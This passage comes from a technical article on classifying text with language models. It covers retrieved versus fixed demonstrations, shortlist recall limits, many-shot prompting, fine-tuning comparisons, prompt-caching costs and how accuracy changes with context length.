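Macro-F1 computes this for each label and averages the results, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels before computing the score, so common labels count more. With 5 examples per emotion, Llama 2 70B had a macro-F1 of 36.1%, against 25.4% for SetFit. With 10, the scores were 37.8% and 34.7%, and SetFit's score varied by about 3.6 points between random draws of the examples. The scores are low partly because the boundaries between labels are unclear. For "I really relate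 to this", the model predicted "realization", while the dataset's label is "approval".

### What the model takes from the demonstrations

Milios and colleagues used HWU64 and GoEmotions to test separately how much the label names, the similar inputs and the correct pairing of inputs with labels contribute.

Renaming the labels "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on hurt performance much more when classifying emotions than when classifying intents. A handful of example comments can't define "remorse" very well, and the word itself provides most of the information the model needs.

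To test whether similarity mattered, they kept the retrieved labels but replaced each demonstration with a random example of the same label. Accuracy on the intents fell for both models they tested, so similar wording had helped in addition to the shortlist of labels. For OPT 175B, the drop grew with the number of demonstrations. On emotions the change made almost no difference, perhaps because comments on the same subject can express any emotion.

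Shuffling the labels among the retrieved demonstrations did the most harm on the intents. Accuracy fell further as the prompt included more demonstrations. The larger model lost more than the smaller one, probably because it learns more from examples, including wrong ones. Both models still scored well above chance, presumably because even a shuffled prompt contains a good shortlist of labels with meaningful names.

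### A label with nothing in common

The method did badly on the GoEmotions label "neutral", which marks comments that express no emotion. With prompts of about 2,000 tokens and 10 examples per label, including this label lowered Llama 2 70B's score from 37.8% to 25.3%. SetFit fell only from 34.7% to 27.8% and so overtook the language model. A 4,000-token prompt brought Llama 2 70B back up to 29.1%.

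In one run, Milios and colleagues counted the labels of the examples retrieved for each of the 1,605 neutral test comments. "Neutral" was among the three most frequent labels for only 9% of the comments, and among the top five for 18%. Similarity search retrieves examples with shared content, and neutral comments have none, since they can be about football, tax or someone's lunch. A bank that uses a label like "other" would probably have the same problem.

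The longer prompts held about 140 demonstrations from a pool of about 280, so most of them probably did contain a few neutral examples, outnumbered by emotional ones. But removing every neutral example from the pool hardly changed the score (29.0% instead of 29.1%), so those few had almost no effect. A reasonable remedy is to describe such a label in the fixed instructions, which don't depend on the search, though Milios and colleagues didn't try this.

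### The recall ceiling

Suppose a model may answer only with labels from its shortlist. Let *r* be the share of inputs whose true label is on the list, and *c* the model's accuracy on those inputs. On all other inputs it must be wrong, so

accuracy = *r* · *c* ≤ *r*

The quantity *r* is the recall of the shortlist. If it is 95% and the model picks correctly 94% of the time when it can, accuracy is 89.3%. A perfect model would reach only 95%, and going further would take a better search or a longer list. A longer list raises *r* but usually lowers *c*, because the model has more wrong labels to choose from. Measuring *r* needs only labelled examples and the search, with no calls to the language model, so a developer can do it before building anything else. (The limit isn't strict in Milios's experiments, since the model could name a label it hadn't been shown.)

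When a search leaves the true label off the list, the loss in accuracy depends on whether the model would have chosen that label if it had been listed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023) describes a test that restored the true label to lists where the search had missed it. Most models still did worse on these cases than on cases where the search had found the label, but GPT-4 did about equally well on both. With a strong model, then, a poor search causes errors on inputs the model would otherwise have got right.

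When an input can have several labels, the ceiling takes a different form. Let *P* be the number of true labels across all documents, TP the number the model finds and FP the number of wrong labels it adds. The number it misses is *P* − TP, which gives

micro-F1 = 2 TP / (*P* + TP + FP) ≤ 2 TP / (*P* + TP) ≤ 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

The last step holds because the middle expression rises with TP, and TP can't exceed *rP*. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, proves this and applies it to a version of EURLEX57K, a collection of European Union laws, with 100 subject labels and an average of 5.3 per law. An encoder compared each law with a text for each label and kept the 32 closest labels. These included only 31.2% of the true labels, or about 1.7 of the 5.3. A perfect model choosing from the 32 would name only the true labels among them,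 giving 100% precision, 31.2% recall and a micro-F1 of about 47%.

| Labels on the shortlist | True labels included | Expected from a random list | Highest possible micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.4% | 16% | 32.5% |
| 32 | 31.2% | 32% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 49.7% | 64% | 66.4% |

(The last column follows from the formula. Kumar gives 29.1% for 16 labels, which doesn't.)

Choosing 32 labels at random would have done as well as the encoder, and choosing 64 at random would have done better. The result is therefore evidence that this search failed completely, not evidence of what 32-label shortlists can do in general. The 47% ceiling doesn't explain most of the low scores either. The best method that worked only from the shortlist, without training on the task, had a micro-F1 of 11.9%, far below that ceiling. SetFit, which was trained on a few examples per label and could choose from all 100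 labels, had 39.7%. The models that worked from the shortlist had 8 billion weights or fewer, and they were evidently poor at judging the labels they were given.

### When the true label is missing

Ideally, a model would say so when no label on its list is correct. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) reports a test of this on 1,000 messages from Banking-77. With all 77 label names in the prompt and no demonstrations, GPT-4o got 69.4% right. The researchers then removed the true label from the list and told the model to answer "none-of-them" if nothing fitted. GPT-4o gave that answer for 6.2% of the messages. When "none-of-them" was also listed as an option, the model chose it for only 1.8%. Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse in both cases.

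The same models were much better at noticing that the right answer was missing when there were few options. On questions about children's stories with four possible answers, GPT-4o recognised about 80% of these cases, and people recognised 96% or more. Banking-77 is harder because similar labels remain when the right one is removed, such as "pending_card_payment" when "card_payment_not_recognised" is gone. The researchers didn't test people on the bank messages, and some of them might have chosen the similar label too. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more likely to reject a list that lacks the right answer. Still, a developer shouldn't count on the model to report that the search has failed.

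Demonstrations can strengthen this tendency. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave three small models eight demonstrations of animal descriptions labeled dog, cat, bird or fish. When the prompt included all four labels, the models correctly labeled 78% to 92% of the dog descriptions. When no demonstration was labeled "dog", the probability of that answer fell by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4, and accuracy on dog descriptions fell to 1% for Pythia 1B, 44% for Llama 3.2 1B and 46% for Qwen3 8B.

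Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as the complete list of possible answers. That fits Pythia, but the other two models still named almost half of the dogs correctly without having seen the label. A prompt whose demonstrations all have the same label is a more dangerous case for similarity search. Accuracy on the other animals then fell to 0% in all three models. In a similar test with two labels, one correctly labelled demonstration of the other kind, placed last, raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. All of these were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. In a Llama model with such training, used in its normal chat format, the accuracy gap between one-sided and balanced prompts in the two-label test shrank to 18 points. No model in the study had more than 8 billion weights, so the effect could be much smaller in a leading model of late 2026.

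### Names and descriptions without demonstrations

Listing every label name in the instructions removes the ceiling and works well with caching. It also takes little space, since 77 names at 10 tokens each need 770 tokens, about a third of what one demonstration per label takes.

A list of names doesn't define the boundaries between labels, however. GPT-4o's 69.4% on Banking-77 is well below the 86% to 89% that the much weaker Llama 2 7B reached with 20 retrieved demonstrations. The two studies used different test samples, but that can hardly explain a gap of 17 points. Even the score for names alone may overstate how well some models would do with a company's private labels, which they haven't seen before. When the researchers replaced the underscores in the label names with hyphens, Llama 3 still wrote underscores in some of its answers, which suggests that it had seen the dataset in training.

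Descriptions can supply the missing boundaries between labels. In *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025) used Mistral 7B and a few training examples to write a description of about 50 words for each Banking-77 label. When they put all the names and descriptions into one prompt, the same model's macro-F1 was 4.0%. They then had an encoder rank the labels by how well their descriptions matched the message, and the model answered yes or no to each label in turn until it accepted one.

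| Procedure | Macro-F1 | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|
| All names and descriptions in one prompt | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| One label at a time, in random order | 58.4 | 42.5 |
| One label at a time, best match first | 68.3 | 18.8 |
| The same, stopping after five labels | 73.4 | 3.8 |

With label names only, the best-match-first procedure had a macro-F1 of 55.6%, so the descriptions added nearly 13 points. GPT-4o did much better with a label list, so the 4.0% reflects the difficulty a 7-billion-parameter model has with a long prompt more than a weakness of label lists.

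The score in the last row makes the procedure look better than it is, because it leaves out messages for which the model accepted none of the five labels. The procedure labelled 88.7% of the messages and got 74.7% of those right, which is about 66% of all messages. Without the limit, it got 66.8% right. Going beyond the fifth label added almost no correct answers, but it took much more time and produced many wrong labels. Stopping early is a sensible way to decide which messages to send to a person. Walshe and colleagues used a stricter version on a private bank dataset with 61 categories, considering only the top label and requiring five separate runs to agree on it. This labelled 35.5% of the messages with a micro-F1 of 82.2%, while a single run over five labels labelled 70.7% with a micro-F1 of 61.5%.

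The wording of yes-or-no questions also affects results. Kumar first asked whether a news article "expresses" each topic, which gave a micro-F1 of 60.6% on 20 topics. Asking whether each topic was the article's main topic raised this to 80.5%, or to an average of 78.1% over three runs.

### Thousands of labels

Medical coders choose from thousands of codes for each patient's record, and online shops have labels for hundreds of thousands of products. The MIMIC-III hospital dataset has 8,930 codes. At 10 tokens each, the names alone take about 89,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window and costs less than 2 cents per call at Claude Fable 5.2's cached price. Adding a fifty-word description of each code would raise the total to roughly 700,000 tokens. One of Amazon's public test sets has 1.3 million labels. Even at five tokens per name, that list would fill more than six of these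 windows.

Systems for label sets of this size usually search the labels first. *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (2026) describes how to match job advertisements to the official definitions of skills in ESCO, a European classification, without any hand-labelled advertisements. This method can find a label nobody has used yet, but it does not learn from past labelling.

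Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Encoders for Extreme Multi-Label Text Classification*, search stored inputs and label texts together. If *w*ₖ is the weight of a retrieved item *k*, based on its similarity to the new input and scaled so that all the weights add up to 1, the score of a label is

score(label) = λ · (sum of *w*ₖ over stored inputs with this label) + (1 − λ) · *w*(text of this label)

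Suppose λ is 0.5 and the search finds a stored input with labels A and B (weight 0.5), the text of label C (0.3) and the text of label A (0.2). Label A scores 0.35, B scores 0.25 and C scores 0.15. Common labels gain mostly from stored inputs, since they have many. A rare label may have none, and then only its own text can raise its score. The method uses a trained encoder and no large language model. Wang and colleagues consider large language models impractical at this scale because they may need fine-tuning and the applications need answers almost instantly.

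A system can also reserve places for rare labels among its candidates. *Ranking-based Fusion Algorithms for Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC)* (2025) describes two searches, one by words and one by embeddings, that each propose 64 common and 64 rare labels. A further step then merges the rankings.

A language model can come in before and after the search. In 2024 Karel D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed a pipeline of this kind, called infer–retrieve–rank. For a hospital note, it would work roughly like this:

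1. The model reads the note and guesses labels in its own words, such as "broken wrist" and "slipped on ice".
2. A search finds the official codes whose names are closest to each guess.
3. The model reads the note again with these candidates, perhaps 50 of them, and ranks them.

Guessing first helps because most of a long note is unrelated to any one code, whereas a guess is a short phrase much like a code's name. The model doesn't need to know the official names to make a useful guess. The search still limits recall, since ranking can't restore a code that the search missed.

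If the labels form a tree, the model can instead choose a broad category, then a narrower one inside it, and so on. Three choices among 21 options can distinguish 9,261 labels, enough for every code in MIMIC-III. But errors accumulate, so with 95% accuracy at each of the three levels, only about 86% of inputs end at the right label. A wrong choice at the top can't be corrected lower down unless the system follows several branches at once.

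Using the label hierarchy doesn't always help. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared trained classifiers on RCV1, a set of about 800,000 news articles with 103 topics arranged in a hierarchy. HiDEC, which writes out a path through the hierarchy, had a macro-F1 of 68.8%, while an ordinary BERT classifier that decides on each topic separately had 68.7%. A hierarchy has little to simplify when there are only 103 topics, so it could still help with thousands of codes.

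Henning and colleagues also gave RCV1 articles to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two open models from 2024. Adding retrieved demonstrations to the prompt typically raised macro-F1 by about 20 points. Two articles seldom have exactly the same set of topics, so the models must have combined labels from several demonstrations. The models still did worse than the trained classifiers on common, medium and rare topics alike, and the classifiers ran up to 10,000 times faster. However, RCV1 has over 20,000 labelled training articles, whereas Milios's prompts beat fine-tuning when there were only 5 or 10 examples per label.

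## Filling a long context with hundreds or thousands of examples

A long context window makes a fixed prompt practical again for many tasks with dozens of labels. For example, 50,000 tokens can hold about 1,800 labelled bank messages averaging 27.4 tokens each, or about 24 for each of the 77 intents. The developer doesn't have to search for relevant examples, because every prompt already has examples of every label. The provider can also cache the whole block of examples.

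Two groups tested prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples in 2024, soon after long context windows became available. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 and found that many demonstrations beat a few in classification and text generation. Bertsch and colleagues concurrently used small open models, which let them compare long prompts with retrieval and fine-tuning and study how the models used the demonstrations.

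### From ten demonstrations to two thousand

Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets. Banking-77 and Clinic-150 appeared in earlier sections. TREC and TREC-fine classify questions by the kind of answer they need, with 6 and 50 labels respectively, and NLU has 68 kinds of request to a digital assistant. The main models were three versions of Llama 2 7B, with windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. For each dataset, the researchers shuffled the training examples 10 ways, built prompts from the first *n* examples of each shuffle, and averaged the results on 250 test inputs.

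With the 80,000-token model, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by up to 50.8. The table gives the best accuracy each setup reached at any number of demonstrations.

| Dataset | Labels | Random, 4,000-token window | Random, 80,000 | BM25 retrieval, 4,000 | BM25 retrieval, 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
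| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

The longer window added almost 32 points on Banking-77 when the examples were random, but less than one point when BM25 chose them. Retrieved examples in the shorter window also beat random examples in the longer one on four of the five datasets.

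Accuracy mostly leveled off well before the window was full. The 80,000-token model came within 5% of its best accuracy with 75 demonstrations on TREC, 500 on TREC-fine and NLU, 750 on Banking-77 and 1,000 on Clinic-150. If labels are equally common, a random sample needs about 15 demonstrations on average to include all 6 TREC labels and 379 to include all 77 Banking-77 labels, so the model was still learning after it had seen every label. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half the labels, Banking-77 needed 500 demonstrations instead of 750, and Clinic-150 needed about 460 instead of 1,000. But TREC-fine needed more, so the number of labels explains only part of how many demonstrations a task needs.

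With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models of 2024, accuracy on Clinic-150 levelled off early. A strong model presumably needs fewer examples for intents like "meal suggestion", and the leading models of late 2026 probably need even fewer. But no model can guess that complaints about the Juniper account go to T4, so early saturation on a public dataset is weak evidence that accuracy will level off early on a task full of private names.

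### The shrinking advantage of retrieval

On Banking-77, BM25 retrieval beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. With the longest prompts, random choice was between 1.8 and 5 points less accurate than retrieval across the datasets. The gap closes slowly, however. The model with a 32,000-token context window could hold 838 Banking-77 demonstrations, and its best accuracy with random ones was still 12 points below its best with retrieval.

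Retrieval also had more labelled data in these comparisons. It could search all 10,003 training messages in Banking-77, whereas a random prompt of 1,750 messages contains about a sixth of them. In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave both methods the same random examples, as many as fit in 90,000 tokens (2,400 to 3,450, depending on the dataset). The fixed prompt contained all of them, and retrieval picked the best-matching 30% for each input. With Llama 3.1 8B, both methods averaged 91% on the same five datasets. With the older Llama 2 and 30,000 tokens, retrieval averaged 85% and the fixed prompt 84%, and retrieval led by three points on Banking-77.

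Much of retrieval's remaining lead in the longest prompts therefore seems to come from the larger pool of examples. A bank loses little or no accuracy by including all its labelled messages if they fit in the window, but it still has a reason to search them if it has ten times as many as would fit.

Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, found a task on which retrieval kept its advantage. They sorted posts and search results, mostly in Chinese, into 12 kinds of illegal promotion (drugs, gambling, forged documents and so on) and one harmless category. With Mistral 7B, both BM25 and embeddings beat random selection by a wide margin at every number of demonstrations tested. When there were only two labels, illicit and benign, the gap narrowed from about 32 demonstrations. But Wu and colleagues used only tens of demonstrations. A random set of 64 contains about five per category, and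 Bertsch's models were also still gaining a lot from retrieval at that size. The result shows that a few dozen examples aren't enough to make selection unnecessary with 13 categories, but not whether a thousand would be.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Anyone with a thousand labelled examples could also fine-tune a model on them. Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Both fine-tuned models chose directly among the valid labels.

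With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the long prompt's accuracy, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the window. On Clinic-150, which has the most labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

These comparisons favour fine-tuning in one respect, because the researchers saved the model after each of 30 passes through the data and kept the version that scored best on the test set. The fine-tuned scores are therefore upper bounds, which makes the wins for prompting more convincing. But the researchers tuned the training settings only on Banking-77, and better settings might have helped fine-tuning on the other datasets.

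Xiao and colleagues got a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B. Using the same 90,000 tokens of examples, LoRA fine-tuning averaged 83% and the fixed prompt averaged 91%. LoRA reached 90% when it trained on the complete training sets of 5,000 to 20,000 examples. On these tasks, prompting works better with a few thousand examples, and fine-tuning needs several times as many to do about as well. Fine-tuning takes less compute per message because the model no longer has to read any examples, and Bertsch and colleagues suggest that training on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when running costs matter most.

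### Lookup inside the context

A model could use a thousand demonstrations in two ways. It could combine them into a general rule for telling the labels apart, much as training does, or it could find the demonstrations most like the new message and answer from their labels. Bertsch and colleagues favour the second account. It would explain why retrieval matters less in long prompts, since the model does the same search itself once the similar examples are in its context.

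Their main evidence comes from restricting attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it processes each token. Each demonstration can normally draw on all earlier ones. The researchers divided the demonstrations into blocks and limited each demonstration to its own block, the two before it and the very first block, while the new message could still draw on everything. With blocks of 50, the 32,000-token model kept 95% of its normal accuracy on Banking-77. If the model were building up a rule demonstration by demonstration, the restriction should have lowered accuracy more. Adding more blocks of the same size raised accuracy a lot, provided each had at least 10 or so demonstrations. The number of demonstrations available to the new message therefore matters more than the number available to each demonstration.

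Even with this restriction, a demonstration can still draw on many others, up to 199 with blocks of 50. Information can also travel further indirectly, because the network processes the text in many layers and each layer can pass some of it on to the next block.

Some contact between demonstrations is clearly necessary. Blocks of fewer than 10 gave accuracy near zero. Xiao and colleagues tried removing the links one kind at a time, with Llama 2, blocks of 50 and 30,000 tokens of demonstrations:

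| What each block can draw on | Average accuracy | Banking-77 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before it | 84% | 81% |
| First block, two previous blocks, itself | 82% | 80% |
| First block and itself | 27% | 34% |
| Itself only | 9% | 2% |

Entries in a real reference table would be just as useful in isolation. The experiment can't show whether the model needs neighbouring examples to interpret each one, or whether the more severe restrictions produce internal states so unlike those in training that the model stops working properly.

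Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested the lookup account more directly. They used BM25 to rank the demonstrations in a prompt by similarity to the new input, then removed either the 10% most similar or the 10% least similar. They repeated this at seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and averaged the ratio

score without the least similar 10% / score without the most similar 10%

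A ratio well above 1 means the model relied on the similar examples. The ratio was high for Banking-77, Clinic-150 and TREC-fine in all six models. It stayed high when the researchers replaced the most similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels weren't the only cause of the loss. The ratio was close to 1 for maths problems and summaries.

Zou and colleagues conclude that maths and summarisation require the model to learn from all the examples together. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that, because a model that ignored the examples would also score 1. The test does show that the lookup account describes classification well but shouldn't be extended to every task.

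The models can look things up. When Bertsch and colleagues put the test messages themselves among the demonstrations, the 80,000-token model gave the right label 98% of the time with 250 examples in the prompt. Wu and colleagues hid one exact copy of the input among up to 127 unrelated examples. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 small answered almost perfectly, while Qwen2.5 7B got noticeably worse as the prompt grew. Real messages seldom have an exact copy in the prompt, so the model usually has to weigh several near matches. Milios and colleagues showed that models do this much better than simple copying would.

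The effects of demonstration order are harder to explain as lookup, since order makes no difference in a table searched by content. Random reordering matters less in long prompts, changing fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. But when Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. Their explanation is that a demonstration becomes more useful when others with different labels are nearby. Wu's experiments suggest another possible cause. With two labels, grouping also lowered accuracy when there were 32 or more demonstrations, and the model tended to choose the label nearest the new message. In a grouped prompt, that label is the same for every message. Both effects may contribute, and shuffling the examples before building the prompt counters both.

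### The price of a cached prompt

The main argument for a fixed prompt is cost. Suppose the bank can either put 50,000 tokens of examples in every prompt, about 1,800 messages, or retrieve 500 tokens of them, about 18 messages, for each input. After the first call, the bank pays the cached price for the long block, but always the full price for the short one. These are the costs of the examples for 1,000 messages, at the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*:

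| Model | 500 fresh tokens | 50,000 cached tokens | 50,000 tokens without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 | $5 | $100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1 | $5 | $100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4 | $20 | $400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 | $10 | $400 |

The cached prompt has a hundred times as many examples and costs between 2.5 and 10 times as much. If *m* is the cached price divided by the full price, *C* cached tokens cost the same as

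*m* · *C*

fresh ones. On Sonnet 5.5, where *m* is 0.05, the 50,000 cached tokens cost as much as 2,500 fresh ones, or about 90 retrieved bank messages. The figure is about 45 messages on Fable 5.2 and 180 on Haiku 5.5. So retrieval is cheaper if the bank gets the accuracy it needs from fewer examples than that, and the results of Milios and colleagues suggest that 20 are often enough.

The savings from caching also depend on steady traffic. Storing the 50,000 tokens on Sonnet 5.5 for five minutes costs 12.5 cents. A bank with 100,000 messages a day would pay little extra, since renewing the cache every five minutes all day adds $36 to a daily bill of $500. A small firm with one message an hour would have to store the prompt again each time, and would pay about 125 times as much per message as for 500 retrieved tokens. OpenAI sells longer storage, and keeping this prompt for 12 hours on GPT-6.2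 Sol costs 25 cents.

Providers charge for cached text because it still takes memory and computation. They store the key-value cache, the intermediate results that attention needs for each token. According to Xiao and colleagues, this cache takes 0.125 megabytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 6 gigabytes for a 50,000-token prompt, whereas the extra weights from LoRA take 0.01 gigabytes. The model must also attend to all of the cached text when it processes a new message. With Llama 2 and 30,000 tokens, answering from a cached prompt took four times as long as answering with a fine-tuned model and no examples. Llama 3.1 uses a more efficient form of attention, and with 90,000 tokens the cached prompt took only about 30% longer than the fine-tuned model.

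### A cached block with a few selected examples

A prompt can combine a fixed set of examples with examples chosen for each input. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) put a large cached block of examples first, then added the 20 examples most similar to the new input just before it. The block held either random examples or ones chosen by *k*-means clustering, which sorts texts into groups with similar embeddings. For the clustered block, they grouped the test inputs (without the answers) and used the stored examples nearest the centre of each cluster. A developer who can't see the inputs in advance would have to cluster past ones.

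The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 to 200 demonstrations on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, TREC-fine, school maths and choosing software tools. The hybrids matched selection by similarity where that was the best of the older methods, and beat it on the sentence-pair and tool tasks. On the tool task, similar examples alone did no better than no examples, random examples helped, and a mixture of the two helped more. On TREC-fine with 50 demonstrations, adding similar examples to the clustered block raised performance by more than 11% for Flash and 6% for Pro.

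Golchin and colleagues estimate that the hybrids halve the cost at 50 demonstrations and cut it to a tenth at 200, compared with selecting all the examples for each input. They get this from the number of operations in attention, which grows with the square of the prompt's length when nothing is cached and in proportion to its length when most of it is. Customers pay by the token, so their savings differ a little. With *s* selected examples and *c* cached ones, all of the same length, the saving factor is

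(*s* + *c*) / (*s* + *m* · *c*)

At *m* = 0.05 this gives 2.3 for 50 demonstrations and 6.9 for 200.

The tests also don't include a prompt with only the 20 similar examples, because they went up in steps of 50. At 200 demonstrations, the hybrid costs 45% more than those 20 would alone. It isn't clear that the cached block adds anything on TREC-fine, where selecting by similarity alone stopped improving results after 50 examples. The tool task gives better evidence that the block helps.

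The researchers also tried the method on three reasoning tasks with a pool of only 100 examples. The best mixtures beat a prompt containing the whole pool by 3% to 6%, even though the whole pool fit in the context. These mixtures repeated some examples because the program selected the similar ones separately. The gain is only about five to nine of the 150 test questions per task, and the researchers found the best proportions by trying several. Agarwal and colleagues had found that performance gains come from new demonstrations and that repeating old ones doesn't necessarily help. Golchin and colleagues reply that repetition may still help when the repeated example is relevant to the input, which would make sense if the model can use a second copy more easily when it is close to the question.

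Xiao and colleagues combine caching with selection. They process the pool once in blocks of 50 examples, using the restricted attention described above, and store the results for every block. For each input, BM25 picks the most relevant blocks, about 30% of the pool, and the model uses their stored results instead of processing the text again. With Llama 3.1 8B, this averaged 90%, against 91% for the complete fixed prompt, and took about 12% less time per input. The time saving is small, and the method requires control over the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have. It is more useful for a pool that keeps changing, because adding a block takes little processing, whatever the size of the pool.

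### Choosing a better fixed block

If the whole pool doesn't fit, a developer has to decide which examples go into the fixed block. Most many-shot studies choose at random. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, instead look for a small set that would teach a model the same things as all the data:

1. Take a small model and put a few trainable vectors in front of its input, in place of demonstrations.
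2. Train these vectors on the full training set, leaving the model's weights alone, and save them after each of 10 passes.
3. For each training example, compute the gradient at every saved stage. This is the direction in which that example would push the vectors.
4. Add examples to the block one at a time, always choosing the one that brings the block's average gradient closest to the average for all the data.
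5. Swap examples in and out, up to 32 times, as long as this brings the averages closer.

If *g*(*z*) is the gradient for example *z*, the aim is to find the set *D* of *n* examples with the smallest value of

‖ average of *g* over all the data − average of *g* over *D* ‖

The selection for one dataset of 50,000 examples took four to five hours, mostly on eight graphics processors. But it happens only once, and the resulting prompt can go to a much larger model. These are average scores over nine datasets, with up to 128 demonstrations:

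| Fixed block | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Clustering by embedding | 55.7 | 53.9 |
| Best of five random blocks, tested on a small model | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| Gradient matching | 58.9 | 58.1 |

Choosing examples by gradient matching added nearly 5 points over choosing them at random, but the gain was very uneven. On Qwen2.5 72B, 70% of the gain came from two of the nine datasets: sentence pairs, which rose from 58% to 77%, and shell commands. On five commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, the average gain was between 1.2 and 2.3 points.

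Choosing well also matters less as the block grows. On four datasets Zhang and colleagues compared 128 demonstrations with 1,024. The advantage over random choice on sentence pairs fell from 15.7 points to 3.9, and on the calendar requests of SMCalFlow from 1.9 to 0.2. Simply having more examples did far more for the calendar task, where 1,024 random ones scored 52.7% and 128 random ones 38.2%. (On two of the other datasets the longer prompts scored lower.)

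Adding four retrieved examples to the 128 fixed ones improved the results again on most datasets, which agrees with Golchin's findings. On tasks with a large output vocabulary, even the best fixed block left a lot of room for retrieval to help. On MTOP, a dataset of commands to a digital assistant, gradient matching got 47.1% right with Qwen2.5 72B. In 2021, Rubin and colleagues had reached 64.2% with EPR, their trained retriever, and GPT-Neo, a model about a twenty-seventh the size. The two studies differ in details such as the prompt format, but those can hardly explain a 17-point gap. A block of 128 examples is still too small for MTOP, and a much weaker model does better when each prompt contains examples suited to its input.

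## Where adding more examples stops helping

On bank messages, examples beyond the first thousand add little but do no harm. On other tasks, accuracy can level off after a few dozen examples, or fall, while most of the context window is still empty.

### Why examples that fit can go unused

A model's attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so a longer prompt has more tokens competing for the same total. Suppose, to simplify, that each demonstration gets a single weight, that only one of *n* demonstrations is useful for the new input, and that its relevance score is higher than the others' by *d*. Its weight is then

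*e*ᵈ / (*e*ᵈ + *n* − 1)

With *d* = 5, the useful demonstration gets 60% of the attention among 100 demonstrations, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. A real model has many layers that can increase the contrast between relevant and irrelevant text, so the useful demonstration's share doesn't have to fall that fast, but the contrast has to keep increasing as the prompt grows.

Similar items dilute attention more than unrelated ones. If 20 of the other 99 demonstrations score only 1 lower than the useful one, its attention weight falls from 60% to 11%. This is harmless if all 21 have the same label, but not if the customer is asking about a payment she doesn't recognise and the 20 near matches are about pending payments.

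Position in the prompt also matters. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the prompt, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted 123 demonstrations by label in *LongICLBench*, however, Mistral 7B and InternLM2 7B could handle only the labels near the end of the prompt.

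A model's window can also be longer than the prompts it handles well, and researchers call the shorter length its effective context length. Zou and colleagues measured it with demonstrations, filling prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens for 12 models. These are average scores for three large open models of 2024 on two groups of tasks:

| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
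| Llama 3.1 70B | mostly classification | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | maths, summaries and others | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | mostly classification | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | maths, summaries and others | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | mostly classification | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | maths, summaries and others | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

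At 128,000 tokens, Llama repeated itself in loops and got simple sums wrong. It computed the number of ways to choose 2 things from 9 as 42, although it had correctly answered 36 with shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect the training, because the long texts Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 averaged only about 38,000 tokens. Qwen2's steady scores support the idea that the collapse comes from how a model was built and not from the length itself. (Zou and colleagues ran compressed versions of all three models, which may have made the drops somewhat worse.)

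### LongICLBench and its hardest task

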